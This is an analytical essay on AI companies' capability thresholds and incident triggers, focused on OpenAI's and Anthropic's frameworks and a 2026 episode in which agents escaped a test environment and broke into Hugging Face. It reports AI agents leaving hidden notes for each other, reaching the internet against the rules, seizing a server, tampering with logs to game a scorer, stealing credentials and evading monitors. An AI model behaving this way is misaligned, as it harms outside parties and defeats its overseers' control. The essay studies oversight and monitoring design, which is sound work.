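Only a few AI models have come near a published threshold for dangerous capabilities, so there are no response rates like those for hospitals or airlines. As with banks, the record has a gap, because companies write at length about models they treat as dangerous and much less about those they judge to be just under the threshold. But they do publish their reasons, sometimes within a day, so outsiders can compare the wording of a threshold with the evidence and with what the company did next.

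### Wording that people have to interpret

Most frameworks use levels that require judgment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In the table, a zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't know about.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
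| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman AI researcher, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

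Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

People could disagree about "reasonably hardened" and "many" as easily as about "meaningful". The speed-up in the last row is the closest to a measurement, but someone still has to decide how big an improvement counts as a generation. It also comes late, because the faster pace has to last for months before the threshold is met.

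OpenAI decides on a level by first running automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. An internal group of safety leaders then weighs the results alongside other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

In April 2025, OpenAI described High and Critical as "two clear thresholds". An early response, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High level for cybersecurity vague and pointed out that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. A model that only helped hackers could be dangerous without meeting the definition of High.

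Other companies' frameworks aren't much better. The December 2025 assessment that gave Anthropic 25% for quantitative thresholds scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and none got more than 35% overall.

A few triggers are easier to check. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised to run a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models passed 50% on a public programming benchmark. xAI set numerical limits on its models' behaviour, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission.

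Even perfect compliance with these figures would reveal little about whether companies stop when they should, because a company that crosses one mostly has to do more testing, repairs or paperwork. xAI's limit also applies to how a model behaves with its safeguards on, not to what it could do without them. In a better-documented case, from February 2026, OpenAI acted on a number by using it to help judge which level applied.

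### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic faced this kind of decision in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Earlier models had ASL-2 protection, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers and much stronger barriers to misuse. A model reached the threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

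Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold for ASL-3, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. Its written policy required this precautionary activation. The safeguards were compulsory unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so inconclusive evidence wasn't enough to avoid them.

Anthropic began preparing its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards before any model needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't require them, but the company expected that later models might. When Anthropic became unsure whether the next model did, it could apply measures it had already built instead of holding back the model while it built them.

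The evidence stayed unclear long after the release. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, wrote in February 2026 that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, so waiting for proof would have taken at least nine months.

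Karnofsky also thinks Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to misuse without the policy. Screening requests and answers for weapons content took work from many departments, including those that ran the product, handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decided which customers were exempt. A public goal that leadership supported made it easier to get busy people to cooperate.

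The security half of ASL-3 was less successful. Some staff thought it required preventing even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it required less. Karnofsky considers the stricter version unrealistic in the time available and thinks the company probably met the looser one without some of the measures it had focused on. Vague wording can therefore cause trouble after everyone has agreed to act, because people don't know when they have done enough.

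Critics focused on changes to the policy. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of altering an earlier commitment. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had treated the model as if it had reached the threshold but never declared that it had. This is a weakness of precautionary activation, because if other promises depend on a model having "reached" a level, a company can apply that level's safeguards and still maintain that it doesn't yet have to keep those promises.

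### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High level for cybersecurity but expected a later model to reach it soon. By December, the company was planning as though new models could reach that level, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg news item (Coulton, 2025).

The assessment changed with GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that serious past cyberattacks required three skills, and that the company tested the model for each.

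| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same as its successor | No clear change |
| Consistency | Breaking into web applications with known types of flaw | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Simulated company networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI had set a "canary threshold" for each of three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out High capability, so it applied the safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" that level, according to Fortune (2026).

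This trigger was calculated, although it was part of a broader one that required judgment, and it prompted action. But small details of the tests could have changed the result. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which was tested with three attempts at each of 34 challenges. Across those 102 attempts, the difference between 87% and 90% is about three successes, which would be enough to move a model across the threshold if it lay between those scores.

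OpenAI also kept changing the tests. It added four network scenarios for this release, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of them. That model passed 53% of the full set of 15 scenarios, but would have passed 73% (8 of 11) on the older ones alone. Harder scenarios are worth adding because the old ones become too easy to show differences between strong models. OpenAI didn't use this freedom to keep a model below the threshold, but a company could, much as a bank can change its risk model.

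OpenAI could easily have argued against applying the High label. It describes the three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a real target. Irregular, a security company, tested the model independently and found that it solved none of the challenges in a suite of realistic multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI was less cautious about meeting the label's requirements. Its framework requires a model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

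OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. The framework includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition.

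The watchdog's reading therefore fits the text better. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, since a model that can't work alone for long is much less likely to sabotage anything. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release.

The second condition was also hard to check. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, using its own experts' judgement to confirm the results. The Midas Project pointed out that one of the company's earlier models already led global benchmarks for autonomy. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

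In the same release, OpenAI was unsure of the model's level and chose the more cautious classification, but when it was unsure which safeguards were required, it chose to do less. Korobkin's account of self-serving interpretation fits the second decision but not the first. OpenAI may have made these different choices because it had spent months preparing safeguards against misuse, while its safeguards against misalignment were unfinished.

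The argument also mattered legally, because California's Senate Bill 53, which had taken effect the month before, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan reports that fines could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state's attorney general wouldn't say whether there was an investigation. A law like this is only as strict as the framework each company writes, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

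### Why Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause

Later that month, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear moment at which it could persuade other developers and governments to act, but it found the levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had crossed it. It could apply its own safeguards when it was unsure, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

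The next thresholds also had requirements that Anthropic didn't think it could meet alone. These implied that it would have to protect its models from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of such security as currently impossible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

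Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, is franker about how the old one affected people inside the company. By his account, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have done the company enormous damage, with little visible benefit to the public.

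As a result, according to Karnofsky, there was enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but felt the pressure and wanted it gone. This is about the most direct testimony available for the argument that people judge a risk level differently when they will bear the consequences of the answer. Karnofsky was defending a change they had promoted for a year, so the account may exaggerate how badly the old policy worked, but it is also an awkward admission for a company's own policy lead.

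Karnofsky gave several reasons for dropping the implied promise to pause. He expected rivals to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, not a warning. With the evidence so unclear, a company that stopped and raised the alarm might look deluded and make later warnings less credible. Promises made years ahead may also require the wrong things, and staff then work to satisfy the letter of a rule they no longer believe in. He thought safety goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. Preparing for ASL-3 had created urgency, but the requirements for the next level were so daunting that people didn't know where to start.

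Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it can miss without having to stop work, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. Karnofsky argues that people will write more honest reports if a bad finding doesn't automatically bring drastic consequences.

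OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

Many people objected to Anthropic's change. One worry is that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, the problem binding commitments were supposed to solve. Another is that a less scrupulous company could adopt the same policy and publish perfunctory reports. Karnofsky accepts that a policy's text can't force anyone to write a good report, and relies on outsiders comparing the reports companies publish. One critic said the weaker commitments were no surprise but accused Karnofsky of shirking responsibility over government regulation. Karnofsky argued that the old commitments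 wouldn't have held, so regulators were better off knowing that companies can't keep the risks low by themselves.

Plainer wording probably wouldn't have saved the old policy. An observable trigger would have given staff less room to argue that a model was still below the line, which would have helped if the pressure was as strong as Karnofsky describes. But the company would still have faced a pause it didn't want, and it controlled the rule. JPMorgan and Anthropic each removed a constraint that had become burdensome. JPMorgan raised a limit it had already broken, whereas Anthropic changed its policy before declaring that any model had crossed the higher thresholds, and gave its reasons in public.

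### The Critical level for cybersecurity

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was unreleased. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several outside experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold.

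Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, because the models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. But he also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the models might not have shown that they could produce the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core.

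The framework's first route to Critical also requires exploits in "many" critical systems, which one break-in doesn't establish. The other route, a new attack strategy against a hardened target given only a general goal, fits the intrusion better, but somebody would still have to decide whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face counted as hardened.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the level. It continued to describe GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model. Johnston also returned to OpenAI's argument from February that its safeguards against misalignment weren't yet required because GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't work alone for long. The models in the July incident, however, had reportedly operated independently for days.

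OpenAI moved much faster with another model, Astra, which had no part in the intrusion. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) says the company concluded "last night", after tests over the previous few days, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

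On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also produced an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

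This evidence is close to what Johnston had said might be missing in July. It still doesn't settle whether the definition is met, since the definition calls for "many" critical systems and "all" levels of severity, and the examples OpenAI describes involve a browser and an operating system. OpenAI could have used those words as a reason to wait for more evidence, but it didn't.

Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The table compares the framework with what OpenAI did.

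| Framework, April 2025 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| At Critical, halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused some work, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on August 28 |
| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring of all work in which Astra used tools |
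| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Released Astra on September 3 with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted to selected users |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework; was still writing new rules on September 28 |

Whether OpenAI broke its commitment to halt depends on when the commitment applied. If doubt about whether Astra had reached Critical was enough, all development of Astra should have stopped on August 7 until the new standard was ready. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing continued during the several weeks spent defining stronger requirements. But the framework imposes the halt on models that reach Critical, and OpenAI made that finding only on September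 1, when it already had new safeguards. On that reading, OpenAI never had to halt. The framework also requires a company only to *specify* adequate safeguards, so a company that had a standard ready in advance wouldn't have to stop at all.

Anthropic's old rule would have left less room for this argument, because it treated unresolved doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold the same as a crossing. In February, OpenAI applied its High safeguards on the basis of doubt alone. In August, it responded to doubt about Critical with a partial slowdown. This was much less than the halt its framework described, but more than the framework required if only a confirmed finding counted.

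The missing update is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had written that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, presumably to have a standard for judging the safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite was under way by August 18, 11 days after the company first said it couldn't rule out Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published almost four weeks after the release, describes a framework still in development for the safety documents the company wanted before major training runs. OpenAI hadn't promised the update, but outsiders had no agreed standard for checking the release.

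OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough, though there was evidence in their favour. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that used tricks to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off.

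But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards, and the model sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Whether Astra could go on sale depended on the phrase "sufficiently minimise", which is at least as vague as the definition of Critical.

In February, Karnofsky predicted that no leading developer would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its work because of a policy like these. The Astra slowdown is a partial counterexample, depending on what counts as significant. OpenAI delayed a valuable product and held back its largest planned training run, but it released the model 27 days after first raising the possibility of the Critical risk level. The intrusion had also given OpenAI a strong reason to tighten security whatever the framework required, so its response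 can't be attributed entirely to the risk level.

### Delay or early action

Anthropic and OpenAI each applied safeguards before they had proof that a model was dangerous. A trigger that required proof would have delayed them, and for Opus 4 it might still not have been met when Anthropic rewrote its policy. This partly supports the argument that risk levels set by judgment allow early action, because people can respond to a pattern of evidence that no single test captures.

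Anterola and colleagues proposed a simulated network attack as a trigger, which allows a rough comparison. They name two models that completed all 32 steps of the attack, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and both came out after GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was already treating its models as High by then, so on this evidence the judged level led to safeguards sooner than the observable trigger would have. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI's decision relied on three measured thresholds, which it had deliberately set where High was possible but not certain.

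That suggests the companies acted early more because of how they treated doubt than because their thresholds were vague. Anthropic's policy required safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold. A company could build the same presumption into a measurable trigger by choosing a test that models will pass some time before they become dangerous. If a vague policy instead requires proof of danger before the company acts, uncertainty becomes a reason to wait.

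The July dispute shows how that can happen. Outsiders could cite a publicly known break-in but still couldn't establish that the models had met the definition, and OpenAI gave no answer. Its silence may not have delayed any safeguards, because the company had begun tightening security after the intrusion anyway. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its commitment to halt development had taken effect, and the company never publicly classified the unreleased model.

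When in doubt, the companies were most willing to choose caution if they had affordable safeguards ready. Anthropic had prepared ASL-3 in advance and found the costs reasonable, and OpenAI had spent months on its protections against misuse. When the rule called for something unfinished or very expensive, OpenAI interpreted it more narrowly or paused only partially, and Anthropic withdrew the requirement. This pattern could be a coincidence, since it comes from a handful of decisions by two companies, and companies with worse records may have published less. If it isn't, a developer that wants its threshold to work should spend less time perfecting the definition and more time building safeguards before a model gets close.

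## AI incidents and monitoring alerts as triggers

Applying a capability threshold requires someone to judge what a model could do. An event, such as a model reaching the internet from a test that should have kept it offline, needs much less interpretation. OpenAI's staff saw several such events in the weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They let the models continue, apparently because nobody had decided in advance how to respond.

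### Six weeks of signs

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates. The company was running its models as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. Some were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Many shared access to an internal server that supplied software packages.

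| Date | Sign | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents left each other notes on the server and reached the internet against the rules | An internal team | OpenAI describes no halt |
| June 27 | Alert: something was scanning the research network | Incident responders, who traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Alert: the server had crashed | Incident responders, who found that agents had taken control of it | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
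| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Alert: unusual requests from accounts linked to the server | Incident responders | Began stopping ExploitGym five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Stolen Hugging Face credentials turned up in the agents' files | Incident responders | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

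On June 27 the monitoring software raised an alert, and responders correctly found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff then decided that the test could continue, and the intrusion happened two weeks later. There seems to have been no written rule that such an alert required a stop, so this wasn't strictly a failure to call one.

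OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks models to hack, so staff would expect to see activity that looks like hacking when a test is going well. An alert about network scanning would have seemed much less alarming there than in an accounts department. Concern about disruption is a less likely reason, since stopping one test run is much less disruptive than delaying a model.

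Staff did much more on July 5, but they treated the problem mainly as a faulty server. They told the server's manufacturer about the flaw and restarted the tests two days later. Agents were back on the internet on July 8. Responders had found the message board a week before the crash, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand why it mattered.

OpenAI says that this kind of behaviour didn't fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it could take several specialist teams. It now plans to list which behaviours require escalation and how to respond, name the teams that must take part, and decide who can pause or end the activity. These plans are fairly strong evidence that the company had no agreed response before. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early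 signals.

The records contained other signs that nobody was looking for. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but used it mostly on internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest. When staff later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the intrusion, they found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for access it wasn't supposed to have. Agents had also shared data with each other without permission, and the more serious cases had increased sharply during training.

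METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) doesn't explain the missed escalation either. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. Redwood Research notes that it mostly covered July 7 to 13 and left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process. According to Greenblatt (2026), OpenAI defined that period. The company's own account is therefore the main evidence about what its staff knew in May and June.

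The assessment does raise a problem that hospitals don't have, because an AI model may be able to alter the record that a trigger depends on. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some tried to tamper with logs to make the test's automatic scorer accept their cheating. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers.

### Making the sign unambiguous

A model reaching the internet was an imperfect trigger in OpenAI's research environment because the rules varied from task to task. Some work was supposed to run entirely offline, while other work needed web pages or software packages from outside. Someone who saw a connection therefore had to find out whether that particular agent had permission for it.

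OpenAI has since moved its frontier training offline, which makes a connection less likely and easier to interpret. If no agent in training has a legitimate reason to be online, every connection is a breach and nobody has to look up the rules. Hospitals can't make low blood pressure as clear a sign, because some patients will always have it for harmless reasons.

The same trigger wouldn't work once employees use a model for ordinary work, because the model then has access to the internet and the company's messages and source code. Monitors have to look for suspicious uses of that access, such as sending confidential data to an unauthorised destination. That takes more judgement and will probably produce more false alarms.

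### What the companies stopped

After July 19, OpenAI stopped far more than one test. The table lists the main halts that OpenAI and Anthropic have described. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and gets feedback on the results.

| When | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | Staff access to an OpenAI model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure in internal use |
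| Straight after the intrusion came to light | OpenAI research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The intrusion |
| Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | The intrusion, early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and rapid research progress |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
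| October | Live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | Claude's unintended actions on real websites |

The halt took time. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on July 19 and reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by July 23. It stopped all training and use of the model itself on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Agents read 956 stored credentials and other secrets in the five and a half hours between the first alert and the first stop. Even a company that wants to stop may be slow to do so if nobody can see everything that is running.

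The first row comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its tests before the model's internal release hadn't caught. It paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and later let staff use the model again. Apparently no public incident prompted this response.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It cited Claude's actions as the reason, not a finding that Claude had crossed a capability threshold.

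### Events or the Critical level

OpenAI cited the intrusion as one reason for the August measures, alongside preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also said progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. A company can't easily separate its own motives, and outsiders are even less able to, but the order of events helps show what prompted the measures.

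The immediate halt can't have depended on the Critical finding, because the halt came more than two weeks before August 7, when OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra. OpenAI didn't publish the start date of the two-week pause, but it described the pause in the past tense on August 18. If the pause was over by then, it began no later than August 4, before the decision on Astra. Early test results could still have contributed, but this timing suggests that the intrusion mattered more.

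The Critical finding had clearer effects on Astra itself, which was subject to the partial halt and to closer monitoring than OpenAI's other strong models. The judged risk level therefore led to action, but mostly on one model, while the intrusion had already stopped work across the company's research.

The case that an event, rather than a risk level, prompted the pause is even stronger for September. OpenAI had confirmed Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it two days later, so the level alone was no longer holding up training. On September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved searching sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days while it investigated and added barriers.

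TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also attributes the pause to that escape. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) attributes it more broadly to a growing number of cases in which AI agents had got into sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to things its models had done. The Critical level may have made these incidents seem more dangerous, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is more worrying once it gets online.

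On July 5, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of a server. The company's response in September to a question to a chatbot was much larger, though the question seems far less serious. Both signs were easy to describe, so concreteness can't explain the difference. By September, OpenAI had new monitors and rules, and it had also had a recent public scandal. If the scandal was the main reason for the larger response, responses may weaken as people forget it.

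Events also have a disadvantage as triggers, because the response comes after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's halt in July didn't help Hugging Face, because the agents had already entered its systems. Acting on the earlier alerts could have prevented the intrusion, but staff let them pass. The August measures aren't evidence that concrete warnings get acted on, because they followed a break-in that another company had discovered and announced.

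### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's main remedy makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. In the system it described in August, simple detectors run continuously inside the model and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

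This rule would probably have changed what happened on June 27. Responders had traced the alert to something agents were really doing, so they couldn't have dismissed it as false, and the default would have been to stop. On-call staff would have had to decide whether the alert was mistaken, rather than whether it seemed serious enough, and any doubt would have been a reason to act, as it is with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards.

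Better detection alone might not have been enough to stop the models from breaching Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its new monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But the June 27 alert came two weeks before it, and people investigated that alert promptly.

The trigger depends partly on judgment. Software pages staff only after it rates a breach as likely and the boundary as critical, and staff can disagree about what counts as "conclusively". A team that has waited weeks for a training run has a reason to find the alert false. If teams are dismissing alerts for this reason, an auditor might see many cleared in the last few minutes before the deadline, followed by further trouble in the same runs.

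Judging an alert's severity can also bring back some of the old problem. When OpenAI replayed past cases of misbehaviour by its long-running model, the new monitors caught considerably more of them, and staff judged every missed case to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource was gone and began looking around other live machines. It also tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. Staff may well have been right about that case, but a mild sign can be the first stage of a serious incident. The agents in May had also started by looking for missing files.

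### Stopping without a decision

On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documents it wants before major training runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a rule that automatically pauses the affected training if no one acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each can veto the run.

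The guidelines also require another member of staff to look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the case, such as a security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs must start at once. The senior managers in charge of a run answer for any incident in their performance reviews. That might make them more cautious, but it could also make them reluctant to report incidents.

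The rule on unanswered alerts would help when everyone assumes that a colleague is dealing with the alarm, as staff in the Swedish emergency departments did. But someone did answer the June 27 alert, and under this rule alone, acknowledging it would have been enough to keep the test running.

OpenAI went further in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards from training to release. According to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), if monitoring detects during research that a model has reached the internet, it pages the security team and stops the work automatically.

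| Rule | What sets it off | What should happen | Who can keep the work going |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | A page about a likely breach of a critical boundary | Staff pause the activity | The paged teams, if they show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| September | A high-priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time | Training pauses automatically | Anyone who acknowledges the alert |
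| November | Monitoring detects a model on the internet during research | Work stops automatically | Apparently nobody |

The November rule is the closest an AI company has come to a full tripwire, an observable event tied to an action agreed in advance. It also activates automatically, like the software in Seoul that texted the emergency team. But the rule covers only part of the danger. The June 27 alert was about scanning inside OpenAI's own network, so a trigger based on internet access wouldn't have gone off.

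To carry out such stops, OpenAI built a central system for tracking and halting research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system fails. The stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their own programs. This should prevent delays like the one in late July, when shutting down one family of models took days.

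A fast kill switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to use it. According to OpenAI's timings for September 20, reported by 日本時事新聞, monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The work stopped two and a half hours after the review began, though the wording could also mean after the behaviour itself. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the work within about 48 minutes of the behaviour, so the stop came at least an hour and a half late. TechSpot reports that the kill switch failed, which could account for much of the delay. Staff may have decided in time to stop the work but been unable to do so.

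### False alarms nobody has counted in public

OpenAI hasn't published how often its monitors page staff, how many of those pages are false alarms or how often staff pause work in response, so nobody outside the company can calculate a response rate to compare with the 3% of pilots who go around from an unstable approach. It has given detailed timings for only one alert under the new system, the one on September 20.

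There is reason to expect many false alarms. The September guidelines call for monitoring with high recall, meaning that it should catch nearly all cases of known kinds of misbehaviour, and a system that misses little usually flags more harmless activity too. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that a related monitor offered to customers can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. That monitor does a different job from the research one, and the warning gives no figure for either.

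False alarms cause a particular problem under the 30-minute rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that the monitors page staff 20 times a month, once for a real breach and 19 times for harmless events, and that staff never clear the real breach by mistake.

| | Staff clear false alerts easily | Staff struggle to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts cleared within 30 minutes | 15 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
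| Needless pauses | 4 | 14 |
| Share of pauses that involve a real breach | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 |

Both columns assume the same monitor, with 5% of alerts being true, but researchers in the second would lose much more work to false alerts. They might then press for a looser rule, or start clearing alerts without much evidence. So the company can protect the rule by giving responders good logs and quick access to whoever is running the experiment, as well as by improving the detectors. Alarm fatigue on hospital wards suggests that this matters more over time.

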